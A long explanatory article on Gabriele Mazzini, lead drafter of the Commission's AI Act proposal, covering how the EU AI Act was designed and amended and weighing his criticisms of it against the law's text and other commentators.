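# Gabriele Mazzini on the EU AI Act after leaving the European Commission

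## Who Mazzini is, what the AI Act does, and where he has spoken about it

Gabriele Mazzini is a lawyer who led the drafting of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He left the Commission in July 2024, the month before the law entered into force. He now works as an adviser and holds two affiliations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He has discussed the law's origins in interviews, podcasts and talks, and has become one of its critics.

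### His career

Mazzini first worked for the EU in 2001, with early posts at the European Parliament and the EU Court of Justice. In 2009 he left for a master's degree in the United States and stayed on as a lawyer for the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in several African countries under the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He told Sampsa Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an interview for the business school IESE, that he became interested in technology and policy there. He also worked with start-ups in emergency communications and smart energy.

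Mazzini joined the Commission in August 2017, when AI "wasn't even a buzzword yet", as he put it in EY's *Gabriele Mazzini*. In Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini* (2024), he recalls that his department then dealt mostly with liability (who pays when a technology causes harm) and that a different department later led the work on the AI Act. In 2018 he wrote a long paper on how AI and EU law intersect, so he already knew the subject when the Commission decided in 2019 to regulate AI. He co-wrote the White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission outlined ideas for a law and asked for comments, and then led the drafting of the proposal.

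Descriptions of that last role vary a little. European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a biography from his time in office, describes him as the team leader who "designed and co-drafted" the proposal. OECD's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a later biography, describes him as leading the drafting and then serving as principal adviser in the negotiations with Parliament and Council. The title page of Mazzini's slides *EU AI Act* (2025) reads "Architect & Lead Author AI Act proposal". He drafted the Commission's proposal, and the legislature then changed a good deal of it, though hosts tend to introduce him as the author of the Act itself.

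The most direct account of why Mazzini left is in the programme notes to a podcast, SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024). According to the notes, he talks in the episode about his concerns with the law's implementation and its potential impact on European competitiveness, and, in the producers' words, about "how that led him to quit his job". In the printed interviews he mentions the departure without giving a reason. None of the Act's rules applied yet when he left, so a worry about implementation must have been about work still to come. He counts over 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission or under its oversight in his slides. He gave no public hint of leaving when he spoke to Samila on 21 June and 1 July 2024. When asked there how the law would keep up with the technology, he answered for the Commission: "we certainly will do the best we can."

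### What the Act does

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the text and have to agree on it. In Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), a talk for diplomats in Geneva, Mazzini compared Parliament and the Council to the two chambers of one assembly. After a law is adopted, national authorities handle most enforcement, while the Commission issues guidance and fills in technical detail.

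The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is modelled on EU product law, which covers products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer ensures that its product meets common requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and can then sell it anywhere in the EU. The Act extends this method to some AI systems. It is a horizontal law, meaning that one text covers nearly all sectors, but it excludes national security, the military and defence. Other EU law still applies, including the GDPR, the general law on personal data.

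A company's duties under the Act depend on what its system is used for. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, in which someone rates people on their general "trustworthiness". High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are legal if they meet certain conditions. For a third group, companies must be open about the use of AI, so people talking to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. All other uses, such as spam filters, face no new binding rules, although developers can follow voluntary codes. Mazzini sometimes speaks of three levels and sometimes of four, depending on whether he counts the last one.

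The Commission proposed four bans, and the negotiators ended up with eight. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine. The legislature added the ninth in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. That ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and takes effect in December 2026.

Most of the Act's text, and most of its cost to companies, concerns high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification under EU law, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in an annex. The annex groups specific uses under eight broad headings, including employment, education, migration and law enforcement. The Commission can add or remove uses, but only the legislature can change the headings.

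Take a company that sells software for sorting CVs. In the Act's terms it is a provider, and the employer who buys the software is a deployer. Before the sale the provider has to:

- set up a process for managing risks, and control the quality of the data it uses;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- tell the deployer what it needs to know to use the system properly;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, and make it accurate and robust.

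The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all of these requirements, before it can carry the CE mark and be sold. For most uses in the annex, the provider does this check itself. The requirements are general (in effect, "good data" with no figure attached), and the detail should come from European technical standards, called harmonised standards. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The Act's highest fines, for banned practices, go up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

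The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's proposal had no rules for these models; Parliament and Council added the rules after ChatGPT appeared. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. If the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack.

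A model is in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a computer), or if the Commission places it there on other grounds. The Commission can also change this threshold. Developers of open-source models in the lower tier don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies downstream, but they must still meet the two copyright requirements. Those in the upper tier are not exempt from any of these obligations. National authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models.

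### From proposal to law

The Act took a little over three years. Most of the dates here are the ones on Mazzini's slides.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission presents its proposal |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament settles its position |
| July to December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate in four meetings |
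| 8 December 2023 | The negotiators announce a political agreement |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, adopt the text |
| 12 July 2024 | The text appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. The first eight bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was to follow in August 2026, with certain high-risk provisions a year later, but the Digital Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating these models had 36 people. Fortune (2026) confused the start of enforcement with entry into force, writing that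 the Act "comes into force" that Sunday, when it had been law for two years.

### Where he has spoken

Mazzini has discussed many of the same topics repeatedly since the spring of 2024. Some sources are much closer to his own words than others, so it often matters which one a claim in the later sections comes from.

Two of them date from his last months in office. He gave the Diplo talk on 29 April 2024 as a representative of the Commission, with the EU's delegation in Geneva as a partner. It is the longest explanation of the Act's structure on the list. The transcript is machine-generated, and Diplo does not vouch for its accuracy. One passage attributes 90% of the Act's "prohibitions" to high-risk AI, where he must have said "provisions". The transcript is a good source for the substance of what he said but a poor one for his exact wording.

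The IESE interview combines the two conversations of 21 June and 1 July into one edited text, which IESE published online on 1 August, after he had left the Commission. It reads as a defence of the law with some doubts. For example, he said he did not think the approach to small companies had been "bold enough". At least some of his criticism therefore predates his departure. Poddtoppen, a podcast directory, lists an AI Ireland episode that introduces him under his Commission title. The episode notes only explain the Act.

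The earliest of Mazzini's sharper remarks in circulation comes from a Bloomberg column of 1 August 2024. Mathilde Androuët, a member of the European Parliament, cites the column in a written question to the Commission, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), for his view that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". The quotation comes through both the column and her question, and Androuët wrote that he had "apparently" said it.

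That autumn he gave two podcast interviews at TEDAI Vienna, an AI conference. SHIFT released its episode, just under 18 minutes long, on 6 November. The other, from Trending Topics, is titled *AI Act Architect*, followed by the quotation "What we Have in Place Now is Way More Than Enough". The programme notes are in German and mostly set the scene, so his view appears only in the title. Without the rest of the conversation, it is unclear whether he meant the AI Act alone or EU digital law in general.

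On 14 November, Mazzini appeared at Web Summit, a large technology conference. Web Summit lists a twenty-minute session, *Behind the scenes of the EU AI Act*, with him and Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor. The listing is evidence only that the session took place. Mazzini also gave an interview there to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, whose video has an automatic transcript. In it, he said they had started from the idea that "ethical AI is good business".

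The Aurora Live interview of 26 November 2024 is more useful because it includes his answers at length, though the editors shortened and tidied them. It is aimed at business leaders, and its tone is reassuring. The Swiss branch of the consulting firm EY published a similar, undated interview. It must be from after July 2024, because it introduces him as an MIT researcher and refers to his years at the Commission in the past tense.

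The two-part article for Brighteye Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in education companies, came out on 11 March and 1 April 2025. It is written in the first person, without interview questions, but Rhys Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, calls it "a write-up in Gabriele's words", so it is unclear how much of the phrasing is Mazzini's. It is his fullest critical statement in English, and some of its subjects, such as the ban on emotion recognition in schools, are of obvious interest to Brighteye. Mazzini still said he was in favour of regulating AI.

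The slides of 22 August 2025, for a talk at the association Digitalswitzerland in Zurich, are the only item on the list that Mazzini wrote himself, without an editor. They are reliable on dates and on what he chose to list, but they seldom give the argument behind a heading.

Two other items from those same weeks are republished older material. Aurora Live's *Inside the EU AI Act* (2025), dated 25 August, is a repost of the November 2024 interview and still has "(Clone)" in its title. On 3 September, SHIFT re-released its episode with a note that it "originally ran in 2024". Anyone who mistakes the Aurora Live page for a new interview could conclude that Mazzini was calmly telling companies to prepare for the Act less than three weeks before he called for a halt to it.

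Mazzini made that call in an interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss daily, on 12 September 2025. The interview is in German, but two commentators who dislike the Act have reported it in English. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes several sentences in translation, while Fredrik Erixon paraphrases the interview in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*. Erixon, who remembers Mazzini from the early debates as "a thoughtful official", agrees with the translated quotations on the main point, but he dates ChatGPT's launch to early 2024, more than a year late. Silicon Continent is the safer source for Mazzini's wording.

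## How he says the Act was designed and why it changed

### Rules for uses

In drafting the Act, Mazzini first chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He told Aurora Live that rules for AI as such, or for every application of it, "did not make sense" to him. The same kind of software can sort holiday photos or job applicants, but only sorting applicants calls for a law. He also doubted that all the uses that need regulating need the same rules, so he proposed several levels of risk.

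In the Diplo talk, he gave a reason for each level. The Act bans uses where "we don't need this technology". It allows high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, under conditions because they have benefits worth keeping. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot is based on human dignity. He saw no reason for binding rules on anything else.

He isn't attached to the exact number of risk levels. He told Aurora Live that they were not "carved in stone" and have no "ontological value", by which he seems to mean that risk doesn't fall naturally into four kinds and he could have divided it differently. He also complains that the rules for general-purpose models don't fit the scheme. If the levels are a drafting convenience, adding one isn't a serious problem, so his objection must be that the model rules apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

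### Product law as the pattern

Mazzini modelled the rules for high-risk systems on EU product law largely because he wanted AI in sensitive areas to be certified "before any damage is done", as he told EY. In his interview with Samila he contrasted this with the United States, where companies move first and the people they harm can sue later. He accepted that the European approach can hold innovation back, but argued that it was worthwhile because people adopt technology they trust. By April 2025, in the second part of the article that Spence published, he was calling this argument "a compelling theory" that "might prove true". He cites no evidence in these interviews that certification makes people use more AI.

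He also had the single market in mind. He told Diplo that without an EU-wide law, a few bad cases would push member states into passing their own rules, and a company would then face different requirements in different countries. The Act therefore stops member states, with some exceptions, from adding their own requirements.

Product law also gave him things to reuse, such as the authorities that member states already had for policing toys and medical devices. The requirements for high-risk systems came mostly from an expert group that had advised the Commission, and "we have not invented anything", he said. He deliberately kept the requirements abstract so that technical standards could change without a change in the law. He added that "too much" of the final text's lack of clarity was an accident of the negotiations.

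Applying product law to software was new, and the Commission knew it would be difficult. Mazzini said that "there was a price to pay in terms of implementation". The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies to start work while the legislature was still negotiating.

His last choice was meant to keep the high-risk list up to date. The Commission can change the listed uses but not the eight broad areas. To add a use, it must show that the use belongs to one of these areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. For example, it could add a new kind of exam-marking software under education. A dangerous use outside all eight areas would need a new law.

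Mazzini told Samila that the reason for this split is constitutional: the EU legislature must decide the essential elements of a law itself, even though the executive could act faster. The EU Court of Justice has held the same in a line of cases that former negotiators of the Act cite in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). Mazzini told Diplo that the Commission can add or remove uses, but the member states, not Mazzini, first proposed the power to remove them. That power is among the changes in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the compromise that the member states' ambassadors sent to ministers in November 2022.

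### What the Council and Parliament changed

In his slides of August 2025, Mazzini describes the Council and Parliament pushing the Act in opposite directions. The Council, working through its telecoms group under four successive presidencies, wanted the definition of AI, the bans and the high-risk category to be narrower, with more room for police and national security. Parliament, where five committees shared the work, wanted all of these broader or stricter. It also wanted rules for foundation models and more elaborate governance.

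The Council's compromise mostly fits this description. It limited the definition of AI to machine learning and systems based on logic and coded knowledge. It also exempted a listed use if the AI's output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Its changes to the high-risk list were more mixed. It removed three uses, including crime analytics, and added two: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. Its changes to the bans partly contradict what the slides suggest. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people to those who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. These details better fit Mazzini's remark, in the first part of Spence's article, that Parliament and Council both "kept adding" to the law.

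In the Commission's proposal, an annex that the Commission could update listed the techniques that counted as AI. The Council removed both the annex and the power to update it. It instead let the Commission specify technical details of the two approaches named in the new definition, but the final Act doesn't include that power either. Mazzini is particularly bothered by the deletion of the annex and the power to update it, which he told Aurora Live made the law less future-proof.

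His view is understandable, because the definition decides which systems the Act covers and experts disagree about what AI is. If the wording misses something, the Commission can issue guidance, but only the legislature can change the text, and the original negotiations took three years.

Still, a definition that determines who must obey a law looks like one of the essential elements that the legislature is supposed to settle. The final definition also names no techniques. It roughly covers systems that infer from their input how to produce their output, so it should go out of date more slowly than a list of techniques would. Mazzini gave Aurora Live no example of a system that the fixed definition wrongly excludes or includes.

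### Where the general-purpose rules came from

Mazzini attributes the general-purpose rules to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. According to Silicon Continent's summary of his interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, the launch created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios".

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk was among the signatories. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised the possibility of human extinction from AI in her annual address to Parliament. European elections were due in June 2024, and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast", Mazzini said. He says "alarmism and time pressure" do not produce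 solid laws.

But the Council had taken up general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT came out. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed to leave these systems out of the Act unless someone used them in a high-risk application, according to the think tank Open Future's record of the drafts (*Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). The Act sorts systems by their intended purpose, and a system that can translate, recognise images and answer questions has no specific intended purpose.

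After taking over the chair, France reversed this on 13 May, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The French text, Council of the EU (2022), justifies the change by citing "a fair sharing of responsibilities" between the companies that make such systems and those that build on them. By 19 October, the Czech presidency's draft of the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) had a separate title on general-purpose AI, with fines for breaking its rules. The ambassadors unanimously approved the final compromise on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's launch. Ministers adopted their position on 6 December, and the press release, Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), describes the general-purpose rules without mentioning ChatGPT.

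Under the Council's version, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would first have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adapt these requirements to the technology. A provider could avoid the whole regime by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The definition of a general-purpose system covered "question answering", so it would very probably have included ChatGPT.

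ChatGPT therefore can't be the reason the Act covers general-purpose AI, but it explains the form of the rules much better. The Council's version still depended on possible uses, and it had no upper tier for systemic risk and no compute threshold. Those came in 2023, after Parliament had decided to put duties on the models directly. Mazzini's slides list the regulation of foundation models under Parliament alone, which is accurate if the term is read strictly but leaves out the Council's earlier rules on general-purpose AI. Before ministers adopted those rules, the employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that they defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". Mazzini makes a similar criticism of the final rules.

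His charge of haste is well supported. On 28 November 2023, ten days before the political agreement, the Council's presidency was still asking member states whether they could accept the basic approach. Its note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has a compute threshold ten times higher than the one in the Act. France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's position at that point, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

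The influence of alarmism is harder to establish. Mazzini, who was in a position to know, says in Spence's article that some of the policymakers he dealt with "focused disproportionately on extreme, hypothetical risks". But any influence this had was on the upper tier. The duties in the lower tier concern documentation, information for other companies, and copyright, which people can want without fearing extinction, and the presidency's note and the French draft both give the motive as a fairer division of responsibility.

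The Commission also did some of the drafting. A version of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) from the last days of the talks marks its changes against an earlier "Commission compromise proposal". Mazzini says "we" when he tells Samila how the negotiators chose the line between the two tiers. In his later accounts, he attributes the additions to the legislature and doesn't mention the Commission's role in them.

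### The threshold of 10^25

According to Mazzini, the negotiators had to find a way "very quickly" to tell which models carry systemic risk. The Act describes these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Sorina Teleanu, who had read the whole text for Diplo, told him at the Geneva event that this description left her "completely lost". It is unclear how a model can exceed the most advanced ones, or on what date they are judged to be the most advanced. Mazzini called training compute, which at least gives a number, "the only somewhat clear criterion".

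He had a technical reason too. Compute is "a sort of combined parameter", he told Samila, because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The usual estimate is therefore:

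training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | below |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | above |
| 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | above |

These models are invented, but they illustrate his point. Doubling the data has the same effect as doubling the size, so a limit on size alone would miss the third model. The line is also arbitrary for models close to it. With 15 trillion tokens, the threshold falls at about 111 billion parameters, and nothing suggests that a model becomes dangerous at that point. The Act allows for this to some extent, because crossing the line creates a presumption and a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

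The idea of counting operations came largely from the United States. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Mazzini says that the order "played a key role in our thinking". Four weeks later, the presidency's draft used the same figure alongside a second test of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final Act lowered the threshold to 10^25 and kept the number of business users only as one of the criteria the Commission can use to place a model in the upper tier. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold, ten times as many as for the European one. Mazzini pointed out the difference to Diplo but did not explain it.

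The Commission can change the threshold. It might raise it because improving hardware will bring ordinary models above it, or lower it because better training methods achieve the same ability with less compute. In the summer of 2024, Mazzini told Samila that the power to change the threshold was "crucial" for making the rules future-proof. That November, he told Aurora Live that regulating foundation models had made the Act less future-proof. The two remarks are compatible, since an adjustable rule can still depend on a technology that does not last, and he told Aurora Live that future AI might not depend on ever more data and computing power. But the model rules do have the kind of updating power that he finds missing from the definition of AI.

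### The objection that the core is the problem

Mazzini puts much of the blame for the Act's flaws on what happened after ChatGPT's release. Two critics who also dislike the final Act reply that the older part, which he designed, is no better.

Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur building software that adapts lessons to each pupil. It would count as high-risk in the EU because it evaluates and steers learning, and he said he would not enter the European market. Those education rules were in the plan before the panic about chatbots. Erixon, writing for the think tank ECIPE, sees problems with the Act's basic legal concepts and with trying to put rights into practice through a law about one changing technology. He adds that the Commission's supporting analysis had "very little to say" on how the Act would interact with other EU law, although he remembers Mazzini raising the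 point at the time.

Silicon Continent goes too far when it counts the AI Office, the scientific panel and the advisory forum among the structures that predate the rush. Mazzini told Diplo that the proposal had only a board of national authorities and that the other three came with the model rules. The presidency's note of November 2023 supports him on the AI Office, which it presents as a consequence of those rules.

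The critics are right on the main point. As Mazzini himself says, most of the Act's provisions and most of the cost to companies concern high-risk systems. Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank head whose 2024 competitiveness report set off much of this debate, was more concerned about the high-risk rules than those for general-purpose models, the reverse of Mazzini's view. Euronews (2025) quotes him as saying that the code of practice and guidelines for general-purpose models "have clarified responsibilities", but that the high-risk stage should be paused. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) still named "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" as a central fault and called the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real".

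Erixon is less fair in reading Mazzini as blaming the general-purpose rules for everything. In Spence's article, six months before the Zurich interview, Mazzini had already questioned whether the high-risk requirements were specific enough for so many applications and whether small firms could meet them. But Mazzini hasn't explained why a design with those weaknesses would have worked if ChatGPT had come out two years later.

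### Is use all that matters?

Mazzini wrote in his slides that "Use is what matters (good or bad)". This is persuasive for hiring software, because the harm comes from a particular employer turning down a particular person. Slovenia left models out because they have no single purpose, and the case for rules on models starts from the same fact. In the presidency's draft of November 2023, a model carries systemic risk partly because its outputs "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it. If so, nobody can classify the model by use in advance, and the companies that later build on it may be unable to fix its internal flaws.

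Former negotiators made a version of this argument in March 2025, while experts were still drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models. Brando Benifei, who had led the talks for Parliament, was the first to sign their letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology. Fortune (2025) reports that they objected to making some tests of models voluntary because providers who "adopt more extreme political positions" could then distort European elections. Fortune's account mentions no incident of this kind. A list of high-risk uses handles such a harm badly, because a political slant in a model would turn up in news summaries, homework help and casual conversation, none of which is a high-risk use. The harm is also far from the apocalyptic scenarios that Mazzini complains of.

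By 2026 the argument rested on events as well as predictions. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Parliament had invited the developer Anthropic to a hearing about its model Mythos, so the legislators' questions concerned a model rather than any one product built on it. In October, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described a debate over recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One question was who should be responsible for harm that a system causes during testing, before any commercial release.

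Harm during a model's development fits awkwardly into a law built on product rules, because those rules apply once a product reaches the market. The upper tier's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk nevertheless covers risks from development. The November 2023 draft of that duty did not mention them.

Jahangir's two guests were not neutral. One was Benifei, and the other was Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause. They were discussing liability, and better liability rules would not require a compute threshold. Mazzini could accept that some models are dangerous before anyone uses them and still hold that the legislature should have taken more time and dealt with them in a separate law. His argument against covering such models in the AI Act is stronger than his argument that only the way a model is used matters.

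## What he thinks is wrong with the final law, and his call to halt it

Mazzini's complaints about the final Act go well beyond general-purpose models. In the article Spence published in spring 2025, he objected to two of the bans and to how the law treats small companies. In his slides that August he added up the paperwork the law requires, and by September he wanted the EU to stop the law.

### The ban on reading emotions

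Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban came from Parliament. For most such systems, the Commission's proposal had only required telling people that one was in use. Mazzini told Spence that the ban is problematic "due to its rigidity". He thinks the software could keep pupils engaged, adapt lessons to them and help with mental health. He calls the concerns about accuracy and privacy "valid", but says a ban is unnecessary because the GDPR already regulates profiling.

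The GDPR covers much of this. A school needs a legal basis for collecting the data, may collect no more than it needs, and generally can't leave important decisions about a pupil to software alone. But these are only conditions on using the data, and one of the main ones, consent, means little when the person asking for it is your employer or teacher. The GDPR also does little about the doubtful science. The Act's preamble points out that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person isn't consistent. Even with a legal basis for filming, a school could use software that mistakes a pupil's concentration for boredom.

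Mazzini could have made a better argument. The European Commission's page shows that emotion recognition is also on the Act's high-risk list, so without the ban a provider would still have to meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight. Those requirements are close to the "well-defined and adaptable safeguards" he asks for, and much stronger than the GDPR alone. The weakness of this argument is that the high-risk rules now start in December 2027, so for almost three years only the GDPR would have restricted schools and employers.

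The ban is also narrower than it sounds, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Silicon Continent complains that a tutoring program may not infer pupils' emotions and adapt to their frustration. On the usual reading, a program may not use a webcam to detect frustration, but it may offer an easier exercise after four wrong answers, so most personalised learning stays legal. The medical exception may also allow some mental health uses, although "medical" is narrower than the "health" in Mazzini's paraphrase, and an app that monitors a whole class for low mood would probably not qualify. The ban still covers software that infers pupils' or employees' emotions from their faces and voices, and Mazzini cites no evidence that such software works.

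### The ban on inferring race and beliefs

Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. In the second part of Spence's article, Mazzini objects that software may need to detect race to find and correct racial bias. He says the rule applies "regardless of context or outcome".

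The text of the law contradicts him. The same sentence of Article 5 exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A company that suspects its face recognition software makes more mistakes with Black people can label test photographs it lawfully holds by race and compare the error rates. The exemption was already in the Act when Mazzini made the criticism. The ban also doesn't cover software that uses no biometric data, such as a program that sorts CVs.

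The exemption wouldn't cover a system that infers the race of each person in front of the camera and adjusts its result accordingly. Mazzini may have been thinking of a system like this, but he gives no example.

Data protection law is a more serious obstacle to testing for bias. The GDPR treats race as a special category of data, which organisations may use only in limited cases. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but did not let anyone else do so. Small companies still found the position unclear. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents them, described a "compliance dilemma" to Hacker, Kilian and Costas for their paper *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025). It said a company might want to meet the bias requirements but be unable to prove that it had.

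In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU widened the permission by replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and AI that is not high-risk. The company must still show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Mazzini was right that EU law made bias testing hard, but he blamed the wrong provision.

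### Small firms

Mazzini would have liked the Act to exempt companies with a turnover below some limit from some of the duties. The Act has no such exemption, but it offers small firms lower fees for conformity assessments, simpler forms and their own contact channels. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision. Mazzini told Spence that all of this helps but doesn't "fundamentally shift the burden". He wonders whether regulators will have the capacity to run the sandboxes well, and whether companies will want to spend time in them.

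The obvious objection is that harm doesn't depend on a company's size, since ten people can write a program that sorts a million job applications. Mazzini concedes that small companies can build harmful systems, and he proposes tiers of duties instead of a full exemption. But he leaves out the details on which the whole proposal depends, namely which duties he would lift and at what turnover.

There is some evidence for the problem he describes. The head of Zana Technologies, a small health technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that a start-up making a high-risk device has to hire a regulatory officer "from day one". Other interviewees said that customers were turning to large suppliers because they assumed those suppliers would comply. The Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026),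 a briefing from Parliament's research service, the Commission has since acknowledged that several of its cost estimates could be too low.

The Omnibus gives smaller companies more help but does not exempt them. The original Act let only the smallest firms use a simplified quality management system, and the amendments extend this to all small and medium-sized ones. Companies that have just outgrown that category can also use the simplified documentation. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that "simplified documentation is not light documentation", because the substantive standard stays the same. Civil society groups in the study by Hacker and colleagues opposed longer deadlines for everyone but had suggested a temporary moratorium for small firms, which is closer to Mazzini's position than what the legislature adopted.

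Member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before, so it will be a while before his doubts about them can be tested. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo shares those doubts. She writes in Verfassungsblog that a company that follows its sandbox plan in good faith avoids fines but remains liable for any harm, and gets little in return except guidance.

### Length, vagueness and cost

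In slides from August 2025, Mazzini puts the Act's length at 144 pages in the Official Journal. He counts over 70 follow-up tasks, nine sets of guidelines, five templates and 24 powers for the Commission to adopt further legal acts. Twelve of those powers are for delegated acts, which supplement or amend the law, and 12 are for implementing acts, which settle how to apply it. The follow-up documents already published came to about 250 pages, 135 of them on the bans.

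These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because guidelines partly answer his other complaint, that the law is vague, and companies want them. Many companies in the study by Hacker and colleagues asked for more guidance and technical standards, and several respondents warned against reopening the law. Their complaint about the guidance was that it often arrived shortly before the rules took effect.

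Raposo offers better support for his view that the Act is too broad. The same standards have to cover healthcare, policing and education, and she argues in Verfassungsblog that a standard that works for one sector is "close to meaningless for another". Her argument also counts against Mazzini's design, since he chose to keep the requirements abstract and leave the detail to standards.

By his way of counting, the Omnibus barely simplifies anything. It removes three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts but creates three to adopt delegated acts, one of them under the EU's machinery law. It also requires new guidelines and a voluntary template, both due in 2027.

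Mazzini claims that the cost of compliance "could be prohibitive" for start-ups and smaller AI firms. But in January 2025, Virkkunen (2025) told a member of parliament, in the Commission's answer to a question on administrative burdens, that most AI systems are not subject to the main obligations and that the requirements for the few high-risk ones are "limited". Eighteen months later, the preamble to the Omnibus described the burden as "heavier than expected" and attributed this to late standards and slow national authorities.

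Hacker and colleagues seem to contradict Mazzini. They conclude that the AI Act itself is "not the main obstacle" and that companies struggle most with overlapping EU laws. The online bank N26 told them that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with risk management rules the bank already followed. The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Some of these people came from civil society groups, so the study covers fewer than 30 companies, and most of the companies it quotes are German. It is a good guide to the kinds of trouble companies have, but it can't show how common each kind is.

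The contradiction is also smaller than it looks, because for a bank that already had risk rules, the AI Act created the overlap. Mazzini's slides list the relationship with other EU law among the Act's complications. The study also found companies that avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business by doing so, which is the effect he warns about. The interviewees' broad support for a single European law on AI is a bigger problem for his position. They wanted the EU to repair the Act, and few of their proposals resemble a halt.

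### From doubts to a call to halt

In the summer of 2024, Mazzini still took the mild public position that the regulatory bar might be too high. According to Androuët's account of the Bloomberg column, Mazzini also feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European companies and benefit the American technology giants.

In April 2025 he told Spence that the EU's model had become "too complex, too broad and too rigid". He added, "I still believe in the value of regulating AI." In his slides that August, titled *EU AI Act – a model to follow?*, he summed up his original approach as "less is more".

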